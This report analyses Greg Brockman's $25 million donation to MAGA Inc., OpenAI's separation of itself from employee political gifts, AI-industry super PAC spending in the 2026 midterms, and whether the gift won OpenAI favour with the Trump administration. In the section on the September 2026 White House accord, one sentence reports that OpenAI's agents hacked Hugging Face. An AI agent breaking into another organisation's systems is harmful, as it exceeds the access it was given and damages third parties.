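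Guardrails Alliance had reported $741,778 in receipts by the end of June, about a hundredth of what LTF's main super PAC had taken in. The employees' donations were more significant than the amounts suggest because of the jobs they held. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the people with the clearest view of the technology's risks were worried. She also saw it as a good sign that they felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

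These gifts bear on whether Brockman's donation was personal or the company's. Employees pressed the global affairs department about it, asked for a company statement and then spent their own money to counteract it, which is more than they might have done about a colleague's private politics. Fearn concluded that OpenAI's researchers were treating Brockman's spending as the company's problem. But the opposing gifts also support OpenAI's position, because treating every employee's donation as the company's would mean that OpenAI paid both to defeat Alex Bores and to elect him in the summer of 2026.

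That comparison has limits, because a president has more power over a company than a research engineer does. Bruce Freed heads the Center for Political Accountability, a group that wants more disclosure of corporate political spending. He told Fearn that donations by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company", and he thought boards should consider the risk to a company's reputation when an executive's politics overlap with its business. Brockman's politics overlapped almost completely with OpenAI's business, since LTF exists to influence the rules OpenAI operates under.

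### What Leading the Future achieved

LTF did well in Republican primaries. All three candidates it backed in Texas and North Carolina in March won, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. It also spent $1.1 million helping two Republicans win House primaries in Georgia in May. Its record in Democratic primaries was mixed. In Illinois, it backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

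LTF's most famous fight was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where it spent money to defeat Bores. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores told The Intercept that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

By October LTF was losing donors. It reported no new donations for July to September, and an adviser to Ron Conway was quoted as saying that Conway regretted giving to it. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put the network's campaign spending at $28.4 million by mid-October. LTF and Build American AI had planned to spend a combined $140 million on the midterms. The $28.4 million may leave out some of Build American AI's spending, but the shortfall is still very large.

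LTF then spent cautiously. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races when The Intercept analysed the records in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In the biggest exception, two super PACs linked to LTF spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". LTF finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

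Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund this kind of spending. Unlike the June statement, Altman's remark was a judgement on its results.

### Rouch's reply and OpenAI's statement

Kate Rouch was no longer marketing chief when OpenAI published the June statement. In April she wrote on LinkedIn that she was "stepping down" to focus on recovering from cancer. Gary Briggs, Meta's former marketing chief, replaced her temporarily, as he had during an earlier leave. He also took on the search for a permanent successor. Rouch hoped to return in a different role if her health allowed. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* gives no other reason for her departure.

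The same reshuffle increased Brockman's authority by putting him in charge of the product organisation while Fidji Simo, who had been running it, was on medical leave. OpenAI was soon asking people to separate the company from his politics.

Rouch had cited Brockman's gift in January to show that not all of OpenAI's executives were anti-Trump liberals. In June OpenAI insisted that employees who donate speak only for themselves. Taken literally, the two positions are compatible, because Rouch's claim was about the politics of individual executives. OpenAI's position even strengthens her example a little, since a donation tells us more about an executive's politics if he chose it himself than if he made it for his employer.

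When Miller attacked OpenAI, Rouch, who was in charge of its image, defended the company by mentioning Brockman's donation, which OpenAI now says is a separate matter. A Trump supporter who found her reply reassuring would have thought better of OpenAI because of the donation. If that is fair, it's hard to see why a QuitGPT supporter shouldn't think worse of OpenAI for the same reason.

Calling this hypocrisy on OpenAI's part would be too harsh. Nobody has shown that the company approved Rouch's post, which she wrote more than four months before the statement. The pressure then came from the right and was about Trump, whereas by June it came from OpenAI's own researchers and was about regulation. The statement also doesn't forbid employees to cite a colleague's donation. But a marketing chief who took the statement seriously would have had to answer Miller by citing her own Republican background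 and leave out the $25 million.

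## What the gift paid for and whether it won OpenAI favour in Washington, 2025 to 2026

When OpenAI distanced itself from its employees' donations in June 2026, MAGA Inc. had spent little of the money its donors had given. Its report for July listed $403.5 million on hand and $12.5 million spent since January, about 3% of what it had available. It spent $131,658 in July, less than a quarter of the $608,896 it earned in bank interest. Its second-largest payment that month, $24,133, went to Trump's golf club outside Washington for an event.

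Republican lawmakers had hoped Trump would spend MAGA Inc.'s reserves sooner. When the advertising began, it was "all about Trump", according to *Trump's Super PAC Is Running Midterm Ads* (Kalra, 2026). MAGA Inc. then spent almost all of its reserves in under four months. The table combines MAGA Inc.'s July report with the one it filed on 3 December.

| Period in 2026 | Raised | Spent | Cash at the end |
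|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 31 July | $111.6 million | $12.5 million | $403.5 million |
| 1 August to 14 October | $48.7 million | $287.9 million | $164.3 million |
| 15 October to 23 November | $9.9 million | $170.7 million | $3.5 million |
| Whole period | $170.3 million | $471.2 million | $3.5 million |

Two published figures need correcting. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the committee's spending for the whole election cycle at about $471 million, but the filing gives that sum for 2026 alone, and spending in 2025 adds about $8 million. EconoTimes' *Trump-Aligned MAGA Inc. Had Less Than $3.5 Million After Midterm Spending* (2026) repeats a report that the committee held nearly $416 million at the end of August. That figure probably comes from a misreading of the July filing, which lists $415,997,638 as the year's opening cash plus receipts,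 before subtracting any spending.

### Where the money went

Greenwood found that MAGA Inc. gave $265 million to No Going Back PAC, a political committee formed in September, and about $61.5 million to another new committee, Safety & Affordability PAC. Together, the two received 69% of what MAGA Inc. spent in 2026.

MAGA Inc. reported only $42.4 million of its own independent expenditures, or 9% of the total. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* puts the figure at $44.1 million, and the difference matches what the committee spent on the Tennessee special election in 2025. Most of the money went to the Texas Senate race, where MAGA Inc. spent $30.1 million against the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, who won, and $7.5 million for his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton.

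The remaining $100 million or so paid for other advertising, polling, text messages, canvassing and smaller gifts to Republican groups. In the second half of October, $31 million went to one digital advertising firm, according to Greenwood.

Advertisements that MAGA Inc. pays for directly must name it as the group responsible. Legum (2026), in *How Trump is spending his $400 million war chest*, interprets its decision to route so much money through a new PAC as a sign that the MAGA name had become unpopular with voters. This interpretation is reasonable, since MAGA Inc. used the new PAC for its reserved television advertising everywhere except Texas.

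The records don't show which advertisement the Brockmans paid for. MAGA Inc. lists its donors and its payments separately, and nothing connects a particular gift to a particular payment. From the start of 2025 to late November 2026, it had about $483 million to spend, including the cash it started with. The Brockmans' $25 million was about 5.2% of that. An accountant could assign them 5.2% of every payment, which would include $1.6 million of the campaign against Talarico and $13.7 million of the transfer to No Going Back, or could assign their whole $25 million to that transfer. Both methods fit the records, because dollars in a shared account are interchangeable. A PAC that received money from MAGA Inc. would also report MAGA Inc. as the source, not the Brockmans.

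Records show that MAGA Inc. had $3.5 million left on 23 November, so it had spent at least $21.5 million of the Brockmans' $25 million gift, even if all the remaining money came from them.

The gift brought little electoral success. Greenwood reports that Democrats won the House with their largest majority since 1990 and will hold 56 Senate seats. A spokesperson for MAGA Inc. had said that its spending kept competitive races close, a claim that is hard to check. PaidForPolitics calculates that only 1% of the committee's own general-election spending in decided races backed the winner. Texas spending dominates that figure, which also leaves out the two PACs that had seven times as much to spend. MAGA Inc. spent $828,000 supporting Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future had also backed her, so the Brockmans had helped to fund both groups behind her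 campaign.

A donor seeking influence may care less about who wins in South Carolina than about whether the president is grateful. Trump has encouraged the idea that gifts to MAGA Inc. are gifts to him. "This is my money that I control," he said of the committee's funds at a press conference in September. A month earlier he had corrected a reporter who said his allies controlled it. Legum (2026) points out in *MAGA Inc.’s audacious new ads* that the law forbids such control. The Campaign Legal Center has filed a complaint, but the FEC does not have enough commissioners to act on it. If Trump described the arrangement accurately, the Brockmans gave $25 million to a fund he controlled. He would then have had more reason to favour them than if they had given it to an independent group, though this doesn't show that he did.

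### Federal policy before and after the gift

The Brennan Center notes that many of MAGA Inc.'s large donors stand to benefit from Trump's policies, and The Decoder made the same point about OpenAI when the gift became public. But many of the policies that suited the company came before the gift.

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, lists several favours to OpenAI from the beginning of Trump's term. Trump withdrew existing federal AI safeguards on his first day back in office. The Stargate data centre project followed, and then OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for government agencies. Jacobin describes Stargate's $500 billion as the president's commitment, although the companies were supposed to raise the money. All of this happened more than seven months before the Brockmans gave anything to MAGA Inc. If a donation influenced these decisions, it was more likely Sam Altman's $1 million for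 the inauguration.

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the day Trump signed the "woke AI" order and seven weeks before the gift. The plan proposed more than 90 measures, including faster permits for data centres and fewer federal rules on AI. Under the plan, agencies would also consider a state's AI regulations when deciding whether to give it AI-related funding. Nearly every large AI developer wanted some of these measures, whether or not its executives had given to Trump.

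The most important policy that came after the gift was an executive order against state AI laws, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. Like Leading the Future, OpenAI preferred one national standard to a different law in each state. In the order, Trump told:

- the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and to restrict some broadband funding for states that had them;
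- two federal regulators to consider whether their own rules could override state requirements;
- his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI rules, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

The order gave the industry a promise of lawsuits challenging state laws and put some pressure on state legislators. It did not repeal any state laws, which a president can't do alone, so a company in California or New York still had to follow that state's rules unless a court blocked them or Congress overrode them.

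Trump would very probably have signed something like the December order without the Brockmans' gift, because Republicans had been trying to stop state AI laws since the spring of 2025. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May, and the Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The AI Action Plan then took up the idea in a weaker form. The order came three months after the gift, which is consistent with a reward. At most, one could argue that the gift affected how hard Trump pushed, but there is no evidence either way.

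OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it didn't think Washington had solved the problem of differing state laws. By September it was hiring people to work on state legislation. Chris Lehane, its top lobbyist, called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules that then work as a national standard. Axios described this as a way around Congress's failure to pass technology laws. OpenAI would have had much less need for the strategy if Brockman's donation had secured federal preemption.

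Trump also dropped a planned AI executive order in May 2026 after technology billionaires persuaded him to, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). This is a clearer case of influence because the billionaires made a request and Trump changed course, but it doesn't show whether a donation from one of them made the difference. Kahn adds that much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI, so he was choosing the industry over some of his supporters.

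### The Pentagon agreement and Amodei's memo

The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026 is the case that looks most like favouritism. In June 2025 the Pentagon had given OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it had given Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling. All four agreements came before the Brockmans' gift.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic later sued the government.

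Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an internal memo to staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and Greg Brockman had given a lot, and because it had not praised Trump as Altman had. The Information reported on the memo in early March. After the leak, Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

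The apology doesn't make the claim false, but Amodei ran the company that had just lost and was writing in the middle of the dispute. He inferred the officials' motives and cited no official who had mentioned the donation. He also didn't distinguish between OpenAI, which says it gave nothing, and Brockman, who did donate.

The best test of Amodei's explanation is whether the Pentagon gave OpenAI the terms it had refused Anthropic. At first it appeared to have done so, because Altman said his agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If the two offers had been the same, favouritism would be the obvious explanation.

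They differed, however, on the point in dispute. OpenAI accepted that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law and policy. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law allowed the use. An official who knew nothing about the Brockmans' donation could have preferred OpenAI's version, because it let the government decide what was permitted.

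Contract terms explain the Pentagon's choice of supplier better than its punishment of Anthropic. The Pentagon could have let Anthropic's contract end and bought from someone else. Treating an American company as a security risk suggests real hostility, and Amodei's account is more persuasive on this point. But the two companies differed in more than their donations. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down the most advanced AI, so Trump's officials already had plenty of other reasons to dislike Anthropic.

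The memo's explanation also fits poorly with the summer of 2025, when Anthropic won a contract as large as its competitors' without giving to Trump. Officials may have started to care about donations later, but the simpler explanation is that the relationship broke down when Anthropic told the military what it could not do.

### Brockman and the September accord

Brockman was already welcome at the White House before the gift, so the events he attended there in autumn 2025 don't show that the money bought him access. He and Anna attended Trump's dinner for technology leaders on 4 September, eight days before MAGA Inc. received their money. A year later he signed a safety agreement for OpenAI at the White House, which could look like a reward for the donation.

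The safety agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dates from 29 September 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the other signatories were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Amodei. Brockman was the only signatory who was not a chief executive. Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, which may explain why Brockman signed better than his donation does.

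The accord asks AI companies to do four things:

- monitor what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, and stop them from launching cyberattacks;
- put a dedicated team in charge of these controls;
- hire an outside auditor to check that they work;
- set up an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

The signatories had already adopted several of these practices, according to Deutscher. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Altman told Vanity Fair that in some sense the accord "has no real power", though he expected social pressure to give it some force between the companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*. He also called it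 much better than nothing and said more would be needed.

Light terms were valuable to OpenAI, whose agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, giving Trump an obvious occasion to be tough if he wanted one. But he gave all six companies the same terms. Amodei signed a few months after his company had been in court with the government, and Basu still calls him a "MAGA bogeyman". If a company in that position could sign, companies clearly didn't have to donate to get the terms.

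### Trouble with Republicans

The gift did not protect OpenAI from Republican state officials. In May 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine other Republican attorneys general asked federal regulators to examine the company before it sold shares to the public. They accused Altman of "self-dealing and undisclosed conflicts of interest" and warned that pension funds for teachers and police officers could lose money, according to MTPR's *Briefs*.

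State attorneys general win their own elections and don't work for Trump, so he could have favoured OpenAI while they attacked it. A better test of favouritism would be how the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that reviews share sales, treated OpenAI's application. That test has not happened, because Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

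The trouble over Dean Ball came from inside the administration. Ball, the former White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which works on policy for the most advanced AI and on how the company governs itself. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* described the company as having been "more deft at navigating Washington" than its competitors, and hiring Ball looked like another example of that skill.

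Within weeks, two of Trump's most important people on AI were attacking Ball for predicting that the administration would end up discouraging American companies from using Chinese models by making it legally risky. David Sacks asked whether Ball was promoting regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect an established company, here Ball's new employer, from competition. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, called him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". Ball replied that he had not been recommending the policy.

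In the posts quoted in Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, Michael and Sacks were objecting to what Ball had said about Chinese models, although some accounts treat the episode as an attack on OpenAI for hiring him. It still counts against the idea that Brockman's money had bought goodwill across the government, because Michael publicly insulted one of OpenAI's senior people five months after his department had signed an agreement with the company. However, there is no report that the Pentagon changed the agreement or took business away from OpenAI.

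Jessica Schumer, whom OpenAI hired in September, was on paper a more provocative choice than Ann O'Leary. She is the Senate Democratic leader's daughter and was policy director in the 2016 campaign for Tim Kaine, Hillary Clinton's running mate. Yet the conservative Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* (2026) treated the appointment as ordinary business. It reported no complaint from the White House and said technology companies were preparing for a Democratic House.

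OpenAI had made Schumer's appointment easier to defend by announcing it together with that of Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House. Schumer would deal with state governments in the Northeast, where Democratic connections are useful, and Harvill-Childs with those in the Southeast. O'Leary's job had been global policy, and OpenAI had not announced a Republican appointment with hers.

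Trump's officials insulted a former Trump adviser but apparently not the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that by 2026 the administration cared more about what OpenAI's people said on policy than about which party they came from. In January, Katie Miller had assumed that party mattered more.

### Favour, access or shared aims

Many other donors to MAGA Inc. got something they wanted from the government. Crosby and Sims (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money*, collected cases:

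- Crypto.com's parent company gave $5 million, and 25 days later a federal regulator took the company's side in an important lawsuit.
- Extremity Care, which sells expensive bandages, gave $5 million. Six days later Trump criticised a rule that would have stopped Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, from paying for them. The administration later withdrew the rule.
- The tobacco company Reynolds American gave $5 million in April 2026. Two days later its executives met Trump at one of his golf courses and complained about a ban on fruit-flavoured vapes. He telephoned the head of the Food and Drug Administration during the meeting, and within a week the company could sell them.

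Crosby and Sims concede that correlation isn't causation but argue that the cases form a pattern. However, they chose donors who had done well. To know whether giving helps, they would also have to count the donors who got nothing and the companies that got what they wanted without donating.

The Reynolds case is much stronger than the others because the gift, the meeting, the specific request, the telephone call and the decision are all publicly known. In the case of the Brockmans' gift, nobody has reported a request from Brockman to Trump about a rule, a contract or a lawsuit, let alone one that Trump granted.

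There are three main ways to explain what OpenAI got after September 2025, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for favour | A request, followed by a decision that helped OpenAI more than similar companies that gave nothing | No reported request; the Pentagon agreement comes closest, but the companies offered different terms |
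| Access | More or better meetings after the gift than before it | Several White House events in the autumn of 2025 and the accord in 2026, but also invitations before the gift |
| Shared aims | The same policies without the gift, with benefits for non-donors too | The AI Action Plan and the campaign against state laws both began earlier and helped the whole industry |

Dates help separate these explanations, but a policy that predates a gift could still be part of a bargain, because a donor can promise money months before paying it or pay afterwards as thanks. Crosby and Sims include donors who had recently received favourable treatment as well as donors who were seeking it. There is no sign that the Brockmans made an earlier promise, and Trump's allies had wanted the policies for their own reasons.

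Political scientists have found better evidence that donations buy access than that they buy decisions. In the best-known experiment, published by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Telling offices about the donations made senior officials three to four times as likely to meet the visitors.

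There is weaker evidence that donations change officials' decisions. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three cases out of four, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes away from what donors wanted. In 2020 Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies whose favoured candidates had narrowly won with companies whose candidates had narrowly lost. They found no benefit to the first group's share prices, which should have done better if donations bought valuable favours.

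These studies mostly concern legally capped gifts to members of Congress, each of whom has one vote among hundreds. A president can order an agency to act, and $25 million is thousands of times larger than the gifts in most of this research. The finding that donations help donors get meetings probably still applies. If a modest donation helps someone meet a congressman's chief of staff, $25 million probably helps with a president who says he controls the fund. But the lack of evidence that donations buy votes in Congress is a much weaker reason to think they don't buy decisions from the White House.

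On the present evidence, shared aims explain most of what OpenAI got. Trump wanted fast AI development with few rules before the Brockmans donated, and he gave much the same policies to companies that hadn't donated. The gift probably made it easier for Brockman to stay on good terms with the White House, though his position at OpenAI would have given him most of the same access. A specific favour remains possible, particularly in the Pentagon dispute, but nobody has produced a request or decision that would prove it. Brockman's stated aim of shaping AI policy isn't proof, because a donor can hope to do that without asking for anything in return.

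More evidence may come out in 2027. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and the Washington Examiner had raised the possibility of investigations and subpoenas if they won the House. A committee could ask for Brockman's messages to White House officials from the months around the gift, and for the Pentagon's internal discussion of the two companies' offers. Those documents would be much better evidence than the order of public events.
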